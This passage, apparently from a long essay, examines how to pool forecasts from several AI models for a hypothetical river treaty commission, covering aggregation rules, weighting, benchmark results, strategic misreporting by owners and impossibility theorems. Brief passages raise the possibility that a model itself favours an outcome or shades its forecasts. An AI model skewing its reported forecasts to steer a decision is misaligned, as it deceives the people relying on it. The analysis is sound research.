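They also consider two models whose evidence is independent once the outcome is known, with a shared prior that the commission doesn't know. Their rule estimates the prior as the average of the two reports, then multiplies the two reported odds and divides by the prior odds. For 10% and 30%, the estimate is 20% and the answer is again 16%, because the two rules are the same formula whenever the forecasts are within 40 points of each other. When the forecasts are further apart, the rule for unequally informed models is the equal-weight geometric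 pool, so reports of 30% and 80% give 57%. Two governments that don't know which of the two situations they are in could therefore use much the same formula for both.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, also drop the earlier work's assumption that the models' evidence bears directly on whether the event will happen. For a river, the evidence may only show what kind of spring it is, and the kind of spring sets the flood risk at, say, 5% or 40%. If the commission doesn't know those two figures either, the earlier rules they tested have a worst-case regret above 0.03. Their own rule, a linear combination of the two models' log-odds, keeps it to 0.0255. In the older setting, a version of the same rule comes very close to the theoretical limit, as does a computed rule from Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*.

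| What the commission can assume about two models | Best worst-case regret found | No rule can go below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One knows everything the other does | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Independent evidence about the outcome | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |
| Independent evidence about an unknown risk level | 0.0255 | 0.0234 |

These guarantees apply only to two models and, apart from the first row, don't cover models that share some evidence while each also has its own, as the river models do. If many models have independent evidence of the same quality but the commission doesn't know the prior, the worst-case regret rises back towards 0.25. Suppose that 75 out of 100 models forecast 75% and the other 25 forecast 25%. This can happen when the prior was 50% and the event will occur, or when the prior was 70% and it won't. A commission that knew the prior could tell these cases apart,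 so agreeing on a base rate for floods may help more than adding another 97 models.

Chen and colleagues also show that a separate record of each model's forecasts may not help. If one model always has more information than the other, these records are enough to identify the one to follow, and the regret falls to zero. But if the models can depend on each other in any way, the worst-case regret is still 0.25, because the record of a model that always forecasts 50%, as in the coin example, is uninformative.

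Levy and Razin take a middle course and let the decision-maker limit the dependence by choosing a number *a* of at least 1. For every possible combination of evidence, the true joint probability must be between 1/*a* and *a* times what it would be if the sources were independent. For a yes/no event with a known prior, the correct odds then lie between the multiplied odds divided by *a*² and the multiplied odds times *a*². This gives a range of forecasts instead of a single number, and a cautious commission could act on the worse end.

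For the three models that each reported three to one, the multiplied odds are 27 to one. With a = 2, the range runs from 6.75 to 108 to one, or 87% to 99%. If the models had all read the same survey, the right answer would be 75%, which is outside this range. With a = 3, the range starts at exactly 75%.

The same limit gives much less protection as the number of models grows. Levy and Razin prove that when the multiplied odds become very strong, the range shrinks towards those odds, and the decision-maker acts as though the sources were independent. They link this to the ratings of complex mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In the river example, ten models that each reported three to one would give a range above 99.9% with a = 3, even if all ten had read the same survey. Keeping 75% within the range would take a limit of about 140. A river commission using this method would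 have to raise its limit every time another model joined.

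## Choosing weights and measuring the gain

The rules for unknown dependence don't require past forecasts or outcomes. But if the river commission has a record of every forecast the three models submitted in earlier years and the gauge readings that followed, it could give the better models more weight and check whether the pooled forecast beat the best single model by enough to justify the extra work.

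### Error minus spread

For a linear pool, one identity bears on both questions. Code the outcome as 1 or 0, and use the pool's weights for each average:

(pool − outcome)² = average of (forecast − outcome)² − average of (forecast − pool)²

The last term is the members' spread. Aitchison and colleagues credit the identity to a 1994 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby.

Suppose the midstream model gives 10%, the downstream model gives 30%, and there is no flood. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, for an average of 0.05. The pooled forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.04. The gain of 0.01 is the spread, because each forecast is 10 points from the pool and 0.1 squared is 0.01. The gain would be the same if there were a flood, as it was for the average of 0.3 and 0.8 under the quadratic score.

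The proof starts with each member's error, which is the pool's error plus the member's difference from the pool. Squaring and averaging gives the pool's squared error, the spread and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the members' differences from the pool average to zero.

The commission can therefore work out the gain over the average member before it knows the outcome. It can't work out the gain over the best member, which may be negative. Suppose the better of two models has a Brier score of B, the other's score is worse by Δ, and the squared distance between their forecasts averages D. If the weaker model gets weight w, the pool scores

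B + wΔ − w(1 − w)D.

Suppose the scores are 0.10 and 0.12, so Δ is 0.02, and the forecasts are typically 20 points apart, so D is 0.04. Equal weights give 0.10, the same as the better model alone. The best weight for the weaker model is ½ × (1 − Δ/D), which is a quarter here, and the pool then scores 0.0975. If the forecasts were typically only 10 points apart, D would be 0.01, less than Δ, and the weaker model should get no weight.

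Using a weight other than the best one raises the mean squared error by D times the square of the difference between the two weights. With D = 0.04 and a best weight of one quarter, using one half adds 0.04 × 0.25² = 0.0025. An increase this small is hard to detect in a short record, which largely explains why equal weights do so well in practice.

### Four ways to set weights

Equal weights need no record at all, and no government can accuse another of rigging them.

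A commission with a record of the models' past forecasts can weight each model by its score, for example in proportion to one divided by its Brier score. If the upstream, midstream and downstream models had scored 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, their weights would be 41%, 32% and 27%. The pooled flood risk would be 13.4% under "adopt" and 12.0% under "keep", a rise of 1.4 points. This is within the treaty's two-point limit, so the new schedule would go ahead. With equal weights, the rise would be 2.7 points and the old schedule would stay. Fairly small differences in past scores would therefore determine which schedule is used. This method also ignores overlap between models, so if two governments ran copies of one good model, it would count twice.

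Regression deals with overlap by choosing the weights that would have given the pool the lowest squared error on past questions, but it needs more data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that combines forecasts from language-model agents that search the news. The paper uses regression to weight the system against prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On 1,610 questions drawn from 322 markets, the system got 33% of the weight and the market 67%. The combination scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the system's 0.126. These figures fit the formula above, in which a best weight of one third implies forecasts that are typically 21 points apart and a pooled score of 0.106.

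On a smaller set of 76 questions, the regression gave the system a weight of 87%, but with an uncertainty range of 42% to 100%. The combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's own 0.075.

The fourth method updates the weights as outcomes arrive. The simplest version multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 100%, as in updating a linear pool. If three models start with equal weights and give a flood probabilities of 5%, 10% and 30%, a flood changes the weights to 11%, 22% and 67%, while a flood-free period changes them only to 37%, 35% and 27%.

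With this way of updating, the probability that the pool gives to the whole run of outcomes equals the average of the probabilities that the three models gave to it, so it is at least a third of the best model's. The pool's total logarithmic loss is therefore at most ln 3, or about 1.1, above the best model's. That is about 0.001 per forecast over 1,000 daily forecasts, but up to 0.55 per forecast over two five-year forecasts, which is large compared with the 0.69 lost by always answering 50%. The method also tends to move all the weight to one model, even where a mixture would do better.

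### What pooling gains for language models

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* is the largest test of fitted weights on language models. It uses data from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that regularly asks models about events that haven't happened yet. The researchers sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same subquestions. In each group, they tested whether any two weaker forecasters, combined, could match the strongest one. They fitted weights on half of the subquestions and scored 1,121 pairs of weaker forecasters on the other half.

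| Rule for combining two weaker models | Groups where the best pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all pairs that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| Fitted log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7% |
| Plain average | 8 of 16 | 6% |
| Equal-weight geometric pool | 8 of 16 | 5% |
| Arieli and colleagues' rule for unequally informed models | 10 of 16 | 4% |

The first column of results makes pooling look better than it is, because the researchers picked each group's winning pair by its score on the test questions. With about 70 pairs per group, some would do well by luck. The researchers also picked the strongest model by its score on those questions, so luck helped it too. For a commission that has to choose a pair in advance, the 28% is the more useful figure, although a pair that had done well on the earlier half would presumably have a better chance than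 that.

The fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1, and often didn't. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the winning weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. With a total of 0.7, two forecasts of 60% combine into a pooled forecast of 42%. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from pulling down forecasts that were too high, which could also be done to a single model. To test this, the researchers recalibrated each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest model in seven of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only two, so pooling seems to add something beyond recalibration. However, they compared the pairs with the strongest model in its raw form, and a fairer comparison would have recalibrated that model too.

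Another weakness is that the researchers split the subquestions at random, so closely related parts of the same question could be used both to set the weights and to test them. A river commission would have to fit its weights on past questions and use them on future ones. Larger pools hardly helped. The best trio succeeded in 12 groups, and the best sets of four and five in 11.

Aitchison and colleagues asked which models to combine when each question gets five forecasts. They used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and considered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 ways of dividing the five forecasts among these models with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the further-trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and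 Grok.

They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. On their score, always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The score fell by about 1.7 points without Grok, about 0.6 without the specially trained model, and less than 0.1 without either GPT-5 or Gemini. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from the others' among the off-the-shelf models, and under the identity, such differences improve the combined forecast. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions and give no error bars. A gap of 1.7 points on so few questions could easily shrink on new ones. They regard the ranking of the models as solid and the sizes of the drops as indicative, but I would be cautious about the ranking too.

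ForecastBench and Metaculus questions also differ from river floods in one helpful respect, which is that hundreds of them resolve within months.

Pooling several runs of one system is a simpler case, and there plain averaging is hard to beat. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues compared ways of combining ten runs of their system:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
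| Plain average of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A language model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A language model weighs the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A language model looks up the facts in dispute, then revises | 0.1125 |

Asking a language model to judge the forecasts gave worse results than averaging them, and the researchers report that such judges gave too much importance to outlying opinions. Of the three methods that use a language model, only the last beat the average. It searched for evidence on the points where the runs disagreed and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change. The commission could similarly send staff to check a disputed snowpack figure before anyone argues about weights.

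Extremising the plain average by a fixed factor of about 1.73 gained more than any of these methods, cutting the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When Alur and colleagues instead fitted the factor on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the factor taken from theory. All these runs came from a single owner's system, and averaging them mostly removes the noise between runs.

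Models can also exchange views before anyone pools them. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, put 202 resolved Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each model forecast alone, then read the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. The median of the three was the group's answer. Some groups mixed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others held three copies of one model. The table gives the logarithmic loss, where lower is better:

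| Group | Before the exchange | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, same background information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed, different information each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies, different information each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Exchange improved the mixed groups' forecasts by about 4% but didn't improve the copies' forecasts. The evidence is weak because only one of four comparisons was statistically significant, and the researchers didn't correct for making four comparisons. They had also hoped to see models pool separate facts, but the extra information didn't improve the forecasts even before the exchange, so the study couldn't test pooling, the benefit that matters most to governments with secret readings.

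### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In each of these studies, one researcher or company ran all the models. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a closer precedent for separately governed models. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups in universities, companies and elsewhere, each of which built and ran its own model. The teams used a common format, listing for each place and week the numbers that deaths had, say, a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of staying below. The Hub first averaged the teams' numbers for each probability, then switched to the median in the summer of 2020.

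*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared this ensemble with 27 models that had forecast deaths regularly up to October 2021. A third of the models did no better than a naive baseline. The ensemble was more consistently accurate than any of the models, whose accuracy varied a great deal between places and periods.

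In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) found that trained weights did not clearly beat the equal-weight median. Some teams' forecasts were occasionally misaligned with the reported data, and the teams that did best in one period often didn't in the next. They recommended the equal-weight median as a good choice for public health officials, but added that trained weights can help when some teams have a stable record of doing well.

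Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that ensembles also did better than other approaches for cases. But the ensemble was weakest as the big waves took off, when officials needed it most. The ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time then contained it less than half the time. Changing the weights can't correct an error that nearly all the models share.

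The Hub also had advantages that the river commission lacks. Outcomes arrived every week from every state, and no team gained from a high or low forecast the way a government gains from a favourable forecast of flood risk.

### Against expert human forecasters

Pooling could beat every single model and still be inaccurate, so it helps to compare the pool with an outside benchmark. The usual one is superforecasters, people who have repeatedly finished near the top of forecasting tournaments. In April 2026 they still led the best language models on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress at the pace of the time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind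 whose accuracy was no longer distinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system, the highest ranked, is itself a pool in which several models forecast and another reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that only the humans or only the models answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) adds that models on ForecastBench are given the market price for market questions. As of August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests.

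Metaculus avoids the first problem by asking both sides the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of leading AI forecasting systems, or bots, against a team of professional forecasters. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
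| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to count as a lead. On an individual ranking, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete alongside the public. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such bots.

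In the summer results, the top ten bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Equal weighting works well among forecasters of similar skill and badly when most of them are weak, as the formula with Δ and D would predict. A commission that chose ten bots in advance wouldn't know which ones would finish on top, so it should expect a somewhat worse result than −0.26.

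These are mostly questions about what will happen, but the river governments need to know what will happen *if* they adopt the schedule. Alexander (2026) accepts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the open problems.

### Grave decisions have no track record

Past forecasts provide little evidence about which model better predicts rare disasters. Suppose the true yearly risk of a dam collapse is q, and one model forecasts q while the other forecasts 2q. The second model's Brier score is worse by q² on average, but the yearly difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2q√(q(1 − q)). The average difference reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, after about 16(1 − q)/q forecasts.

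| True risk | Forecasts needed to tell the models apart |
|---|---|
| 10% | 144 |
| 1% | about 1,600 |
| 0.1% | about 16,000 |

For yearly forecasts on one river, that means 144 years even for an event that happens once a decade. Using the logarithmic score doesn't reduce the time needed. Pooling records from many similar rivers would reduce it, if a model's skill on one river carries over to the others.

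The models won't last that long. A new system has to wait 50 days for a place on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and about ten days for the preliminary one, which requires at least 225 resolved questions. These waits are short because the benchmark asks about many short-term events. Even so, the records that several models share are short. When *Two Heads Are Better Than One* raised the required number of shared subquestions from 1,000 to 4,000, the number of forecasters fell from 70 to 22. The newest one left was Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, although the forecasts ran until June 2026. An owner that replaces its model every few months starts a new record each time, and the old record describes a model whose forecasts are no longer being combined.

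Testing the new model on the old questions would be weak evidence of its skill, because the other governments can't check whether its training data contained the answers. They could give a new version part of its predecessor's weight, since the owner, the private data and much of the method stay the same. But they would be guessing that the new version forecasts about as well as the old one, and it could be worse.

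The governments could also score the models on events that are common enough to count, such as the river passing a lower mark on the gauge, and use those scores for severe floods. But a model can predict ordinary high water well and still fail to predict floods from rain on deep snow. A sensible compromise is to move from equal weights toward the fitted ones only as far as the number of recorded outcomes justifies. For example, the governments could agree to move n/(n + 100) of the way after n outcomes. After 20 outcomes the weights would have moved a sixth of the way, and for a dam collapse, with no recorded outcomes, they would stay equal.

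## Misreporting to steer the decision

Weights based on past scores assume that owners report what their models compute. An owner that cares which schedule wins has a reason to change its numbers, and a small change can be enough to alter the decision. With equal weights, the linear pool gives a 2.7-point rise in flood risk, which exceeds the treaty's two-point limit, so the old schedule stays. If the upstream government reports 2% under "adopt" instead of its model's 5%, the pooled rise falls to 1.7 points and the new schedule goes ahead. Reporting 13% under "keep" instead of 10% has the same effect.

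The other governments would probably never find out. Once the new schedule is running, nobody can observe the floods that the old one would have caused, so nothing contradicts the 13%. The false 2% will probably even get a better Brier score than an honest 5% would, because a flood is unlikely under either figure.

The owner can alter the number by hand, or choose training data or prompts that lead the model to a convenient one. The model itself may also favour one outcome. The commission receives the same number in each case, so it can't tell which happened.

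### Exaggeration among parties with the same goal

Misreporting doesn't require a conflict of interest. Chambers and colleagues analyse parties who share all gains and losses, have the same attitude to risk, and differ only in their beliefs.

Suppose two governments put their money into one fund and divide it between flood defences, which help only in a wet year, and drought relief, which helps only in a dry one. Both value the result as the logarithm of the money that turns out to be useful. If the pooled chance of a wet year is p and a share x goes to flood defences, the fund's expected value is

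p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x equals p. The pooled probability therefore sets the split directly, and each government wants it to equal its own belief.

Government A's true estimate is 20% and government B's is 40%. Honest reports average 30%, which is too high for A and too low for B. If A reports 0%, the average falls to the 20% it wants. B can respond by reporting 80%, which raises the average to 40%. A would now like to report less than 0% but can't. Reports of 0% and 80% are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither government can gain by changing its report alone.

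| True beliefs | Equilibrium reports | Pooled result | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 0% and 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 20% and 70% | 0% and 100% | 50% | 45% |
| 60% and 90% | 20% and 100% | 60% | 75% |

In every case the pooled result is the median of the two true beliefs and one half. The government whose belief is closer to one half has more room to exaggerate, so if both beliefs are on the same side of one half, the pooled result equals that government's belief. An outsider who saw reports of 0% and 80% would conclude that the governments disagreed sharply, when their beliefs were only 20 points apart.

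With n parties, the equilibrium result is the median of the n true beliefs and the n − 1 evenly spaced numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. If the three river governments played this game with their "adopt" beliefs of 5%, 10% and 30%, the result would be 30%, the median of 5%, 10%, 30%, 33% and 67%. The upstream and midstream governments would report 0%, and the downstream government would report 90%. Whenever every belief is below 1/n, the result is the highest belief. For rare disasters, averaging exaggerated reports therefore gives the same answer as the cautious rule of acting on the highest forecast.

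Chambers and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium reports match the bets in a parimutuel pool, the racetrack system in which the winners share all the money staked. Each party's report is how it would split a fixed stake among the horses, and the pooled probabilities are the resulting odds.

With two outcomes, the combined forecast always lies between the parties' beliefs, so no other forecast would suit both better. With three or more outcomes, exaggeration can hurt everyone. Suppose one government gives a wet, a normal and a dry year probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives them 0%, 50% and 50%. In equilibrium, each exaggerates the probability of the outcome that the other rules out, so they report 67%, 33%, 0% and 0%, 33%, 67%, which average to a third for each outcome. Both governments would prefer the 25%, 50% and 25% that honest reports would give, but if one reports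 honestly, the other gains by exaggerating.

A cleverer procedure can't recover the honest average either, unless it uses something beyond the reports, such as payments. Chambers and colleagues ask which pooling rules a commission could obtain as the equilibrium of some game, if the parties know one another's beliefs and the commission doesn't. Under any such rule, the pooled forecast must not change when a party's belief moves towards it. Averaging fails this test, because beliefs of 20% and 40% average 30%, but if the first rises to 30%, the average rises to 35%.

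Exaggerating is simpler in the river commission than in the fund, because the commission has to choose one schedule or the other, while the fund can be split in any proportion. A government that wants the new schedule does best by reporting 0% under "adopt" and 100% under "keep", and a government that wants the old one does best by reporting the reverse. On their own figures, the upstream and midstream governments favour the new schedule and the downstream government opposes it. If all three report this way, the average change in risk is (−100 − 100 + 100)/3, or −33 points, and the commission adopts the new schedule, although it would have kept the old one if they had reported honestly. Averaging then amounts to a majority vote, because the sizes of the governments' real forecasts no longer affect the result.

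How much real governments would misreport depends on what they know and value. A government that doesn't know the other reports can still guess whether to report too high or too low. One that would be embarrassed to publish a 0% flood risk might misstate its number by only a few points, which was enough to change the decision in the opening example.

### How far one report moves each rule

Suppose three models all believe that the risk is 0.3, and the owner of one of them reports something else:

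| Dishonest report | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

By misreporting, a party with weight w can move the linear pool by at most w times the distance from its honest report to 0 or 1. A party with a weight of one third and an honest report of 0.3 can therefore lower the pool by at most 0.1. The geometric pool has no such limit, because log-odds are unbounded, so any party with some weight can produce any pooled probability. For example, suppose the upstream government wants the pooled risk under "adopt" to match its own estimate of 5%. Under the geometric pool, it can achieve this by reporting 0.3%. Under the linear pool, even a report of 0% only lowers the pooled risk to 13.3%. The multiplicative pool is even easier to steer, because it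 gives every report full weight.

The governments could limit the damage by treating every report below 1% as 1% and every report above 99% as 99%. In the example, one dishonest owner could then force the geometric pool no lower than 0.11, instead of almost to zero. But the limit would raise honest forecasts of rare disasters to 1%, and the difference between 1% and 0.01% may decide whether a dam is acceptable. The geometric pool would also lose its external Bayesianity, because evidence can push a forecast past the limit.

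The median didn't move because the two honest models agreed. If they disagree, a dishonest third report can move it, but only within the range between their reports. In the river case, the upstream government can't lower the median under "adopt" because its report is already the lowest. The midstream government can move it anywhere from 5% to 30%. The drawback, described earlier, is that a lone model with good evidence can't move the median far either.

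### Several models from one owner

An owner can also gain influence without reporting a single false number, by entering more models. Suppose the upstream government enters copies of its model, all of which honestly give 5% under "adopt":

| Upstream models in the pool | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

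With the linear pool, one extra copy is enough to change the decision. The pooled risk under "keep" falls too, from 12.3% to 11.8%, but the rise in risk is now only 0.75 points, well inside the treaty's limit. The median resisted a false report, but it protects less against copies, because an upstream government with three of the five models controls it completely.

The obvious fix is to count by owner. Each government combines its own models into one forecast, and the commission pools the three forecasts using weights set in the treaty, so a government gains no influence by adding copies of a model.

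Counting by owner leaves several problems open. The governments have to define an owner. A federal country might ask for a seat for each of its riverside states, and a company might enter through subsidiaries. Two governments that adapt the same open-weight model count as two owners even if their forecasts share most of their errors. Counting by owner can also waste information, because a government with three genuinely different models gets no more weight than a government with one. An owner can still run twenty versions of its model in private and submit the most convenient result. To prevent that, each government could register one model and one prompt before anyone writes the question, although the governments would need a way to check that the registered model produced the forecast.

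### Rules that resist exaggeration

A rule is *strategyproof* if no party can get a result it likes better by misreporting. Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on the parties' preferences. The usual assumption is that each party has a favourite value for the pooled number and, on either side of it, likes values less the further away they are.

For a single number, the economist Hervé Moulin found all the strategyproof rules that treat the parties alike. Each one takes the median of the parties' reports and some fixed numbers, which Moulin called phantom voters. If the rule also has to return the shared number when all parties agree, n parties need n − 1 phantoms. With three governments, the phantoms could be:

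- 0% and 100%, which cancel out and leave the plain median;
- 100% and 100%, which give the highest report;
- 33% and 67%, which give honestly the same answer that averaging gives after everyone has exaggerated.

Taking the highest report counts as strategyproof here, even though any owner can block a plan by raising one number, because the guarantee only covers parties that want the pooled figure to match their beliefs. A government with money at stake prefers a different number and will report that instead. Suppose the midstream government believes its model's 10% under "adopt" but privately wants to keep the old schedule. Under the median rule, reporting 15% makes the pooled rise three points, and the old schedule stays. The median limits how far such a party can move the result, but the party still has an incentive to misreport.

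Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, extend Moulin's rules to whole distributions. They have in mind events like volcanic eruptions, which are too distant or too catastrophic for a commission to pay experts for accuracy. Their method needs outcomes with a natural order, such as water levels. For every level, each expert's distribution gives a probability that the river stays at or below it. A rule is *level-strategyproof* if no expert can misreport to bring the pooled probability at any level closer to the probability it believes.

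The simplest such rule takes the median at each level. Earlier, three models gave no flood, a minor flood and a severe flood probabilities of 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60, and taking the median of each outcome produced a total of only 60%. Taking the median level by level avoids this:

| | No flood | At most a minor flood |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Model 3 | 20% | 40% |
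| Median | 20% | 80% |

The pooled forecast is 20% for no flood, 80% − 20% = 60% for a minor flood, and 20% for a severe one, which adds up to 100%. This method always gives valid probabilities because each model's cumulative probabilities never fall from one level to the next, so their medians don't either.

The pooled forecast here is exactly model 2's. Whenever the experts have the same order from most to least optimistic at every level, the rule copies one expert's forecast instead of blending them, which Laraki and Varloot consider its main drawback. They propose an alternative that uses the evenly spaced phantoms, which gives a third for each outcome in this example, the same as the plain average. But suppose two models give 40/5/55 and 60/5/35. With one phantom at 50%, the pooled chances of no flood and of at most a minor flood are both 50%, so a minor flood gets a probability of zero,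 although both models put it at 5%. For rare events, the evenly spaced phantoms also make the pooled forecast equal to the highest one, as in the game with the fund.

### Why resistance conflicts with consistency

Level-strategyproof rules protect the probability of staying below a level from manipulation, but not the probability of landing between two levels. Model 1's honest forecast in the table gives a minor flood a 20% chance, while the pooled forecast gives it 60%. If the model reports 60/0/40 instead, the median for "at most a minor flood" falls to 60%, and the pooled chance of a minor flood falls to 40%, closer to its honest forecast. But the pooled chance of a severe flood rises from 20% to 40%, further from its honest forecast, so whether the model's owner benefits depends on which flood the owner cares about.

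Every reasonable rule for combining forecasts sometimes lets a party steer the result by misreporting. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if a party can ever bring the pooled probability of any event closer to its own by misreporting. They prove that when the forecasts cover more than a single event and its opposite, a rule that can't be manipulated must either always adopt the same party's forecast or sometimes reject a forecast that all parties share.

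The proof uses the theorem about event-by-event pooling:

1. If the pooled probability of a flood depended on answers to other questions, a party could shift it by misreporting those answers. A rule that can't be manipulated therefore has to pool event by event.
2. The only event-by-event rule that always keeps a shared forecast is the linear pool.
3. Anyone who finds an average too high can lower it by reporting less, unless one party already has all the weight.

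Their definition concerns opportunities to steer the decision by misreporting, and doesn't assume anything about what the parties want. A party may have an opportunity and not use it, either because it doesn't know the other reports or because it cares about telling the truth.

The 2026 paper by Dietrich and List extends the result from probabilities to any set of three or more linked quantities, such as the panel's productivity, workforce and GDP. Any rule for pooling such quantities can be manipulated if it meets the first four of the paper's six conditions, which include giving a consistent result and treating all parties alike. The median is safe from manipulation for each quantity separately, but the three medians may contradict one another.

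The treaty's own test is an example of this because it involves three linked numbers: the risk under "adopt", the risk under "keep", and the change between them. Suppose the commission takes the median of each risk, giving 10% and 12%, and subtracts to get a change of −2 points. The upstream government believes the change is −5. If it reports 15% under "keep" instead of 10%, the median for "keep" rises to 15% and the calculated change becomes −5. To prevent this, the commission could take the median of the three reported changes, −5, −2 and +15, which no government can move closer to its own figure by misreporting. A median change above two points means that most models forecast a rise of more than two points, so this rule is again a majority vote, but no government needs to lie. The published levels of risk may then not match the published change, and a commission that also needs the levels,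 for example to set insurance premiums, has to accept the mismatch.

A separate impossibility theorem applies to the geometric pool. In June 2026, *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* extended a result about exchanges that set prices by formula to cover opinion pools. The paper uses the Aitchison distance between forecasts, which compares the ratios between outcomes' probabilities on a logarithmic scale. For a yes/no event, this distance is proportional to the difference in log-odds. It suits the geometric pool because that pool is the average of the reports under this distance, just as the linear pool is their average on the ordinary scale.

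The theorem covers forecasts with three or more outcomes. No pool can be externally Bayesian, keep unanimous forecasts, treat the parties alike, respond continuously to the reports, and also be strategyproof under this distance. The first four conditions, with some technical ones, force the geometric pool. As the upstream government's 0.3% illustrated, any party that has part of the weight can then move the result to exactly its own belief, by reporting

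log-odds = (log-odds it wants − the others' weighted log-odds) / its own weight,

and the same works for each ratio between outcomes when there are more than two. If the parties need not be treated alike, the only pool that survives is one that copies a single party.

Both impossibilities arise because a pool that correctly handles evidence or sums has to respond to the size of every report, so a larger lie has a larger effect. To resist lies, a pool has to respond mainly to the reports' order, which alone doesn't contain enough information to keep several linked probabilities consistent.

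The clash disappears for a single yes/no event. There, the plain median of an odd number of reports is strategyproof and also externally Bayesian. Shared evidence adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, so the middle report stays in the middle. If a soil reading triples the odds of a flood, the river's median of 10% becomes 25%, whether the governments update before pooling or after. The table compares the rules for equally weighted parties that want the pooled probabilities to match their own:

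| Rule | Probabilities add up | Same result if shared evidence comes before or after pooling | A party can gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | yes | no | yes |
| Geometric pool | yes | yes | yes |
| Median, one yes/no event, odd number of models | yes | yes | no |
| Median of each outcome, three or more outcomes | not always | not defined without rescaling | no, until someone rescales |
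| Median at each level of an ordered scale | yes | no | only for events between two levels |

In the example above, the level-by-level median fails the third column's test. If new evidence rules out a severe flood, updating the pooled 20/60/20 forecast puts the probability of no flood at 25%. Updating the three models' forecasts before pooling gives probabilities of 75%, 25% and 50%, and their median is 50%.

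The river governments could therefore get a rule that resists misreporting simply by asking one yes/no question per decision. The more detailed the forecast they want, the more they have to choose between a pool that handles the details consistently and one that the models' owners can't steer.

### Whether language models shade their forecasts

The theory assumes that someone will exaggerate if they benefit from it. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found strong evidence that human forecasters in a real tournament did misreport when the timing of rewards gave them a reason to. For AI models, the evidence is recent and indirect.

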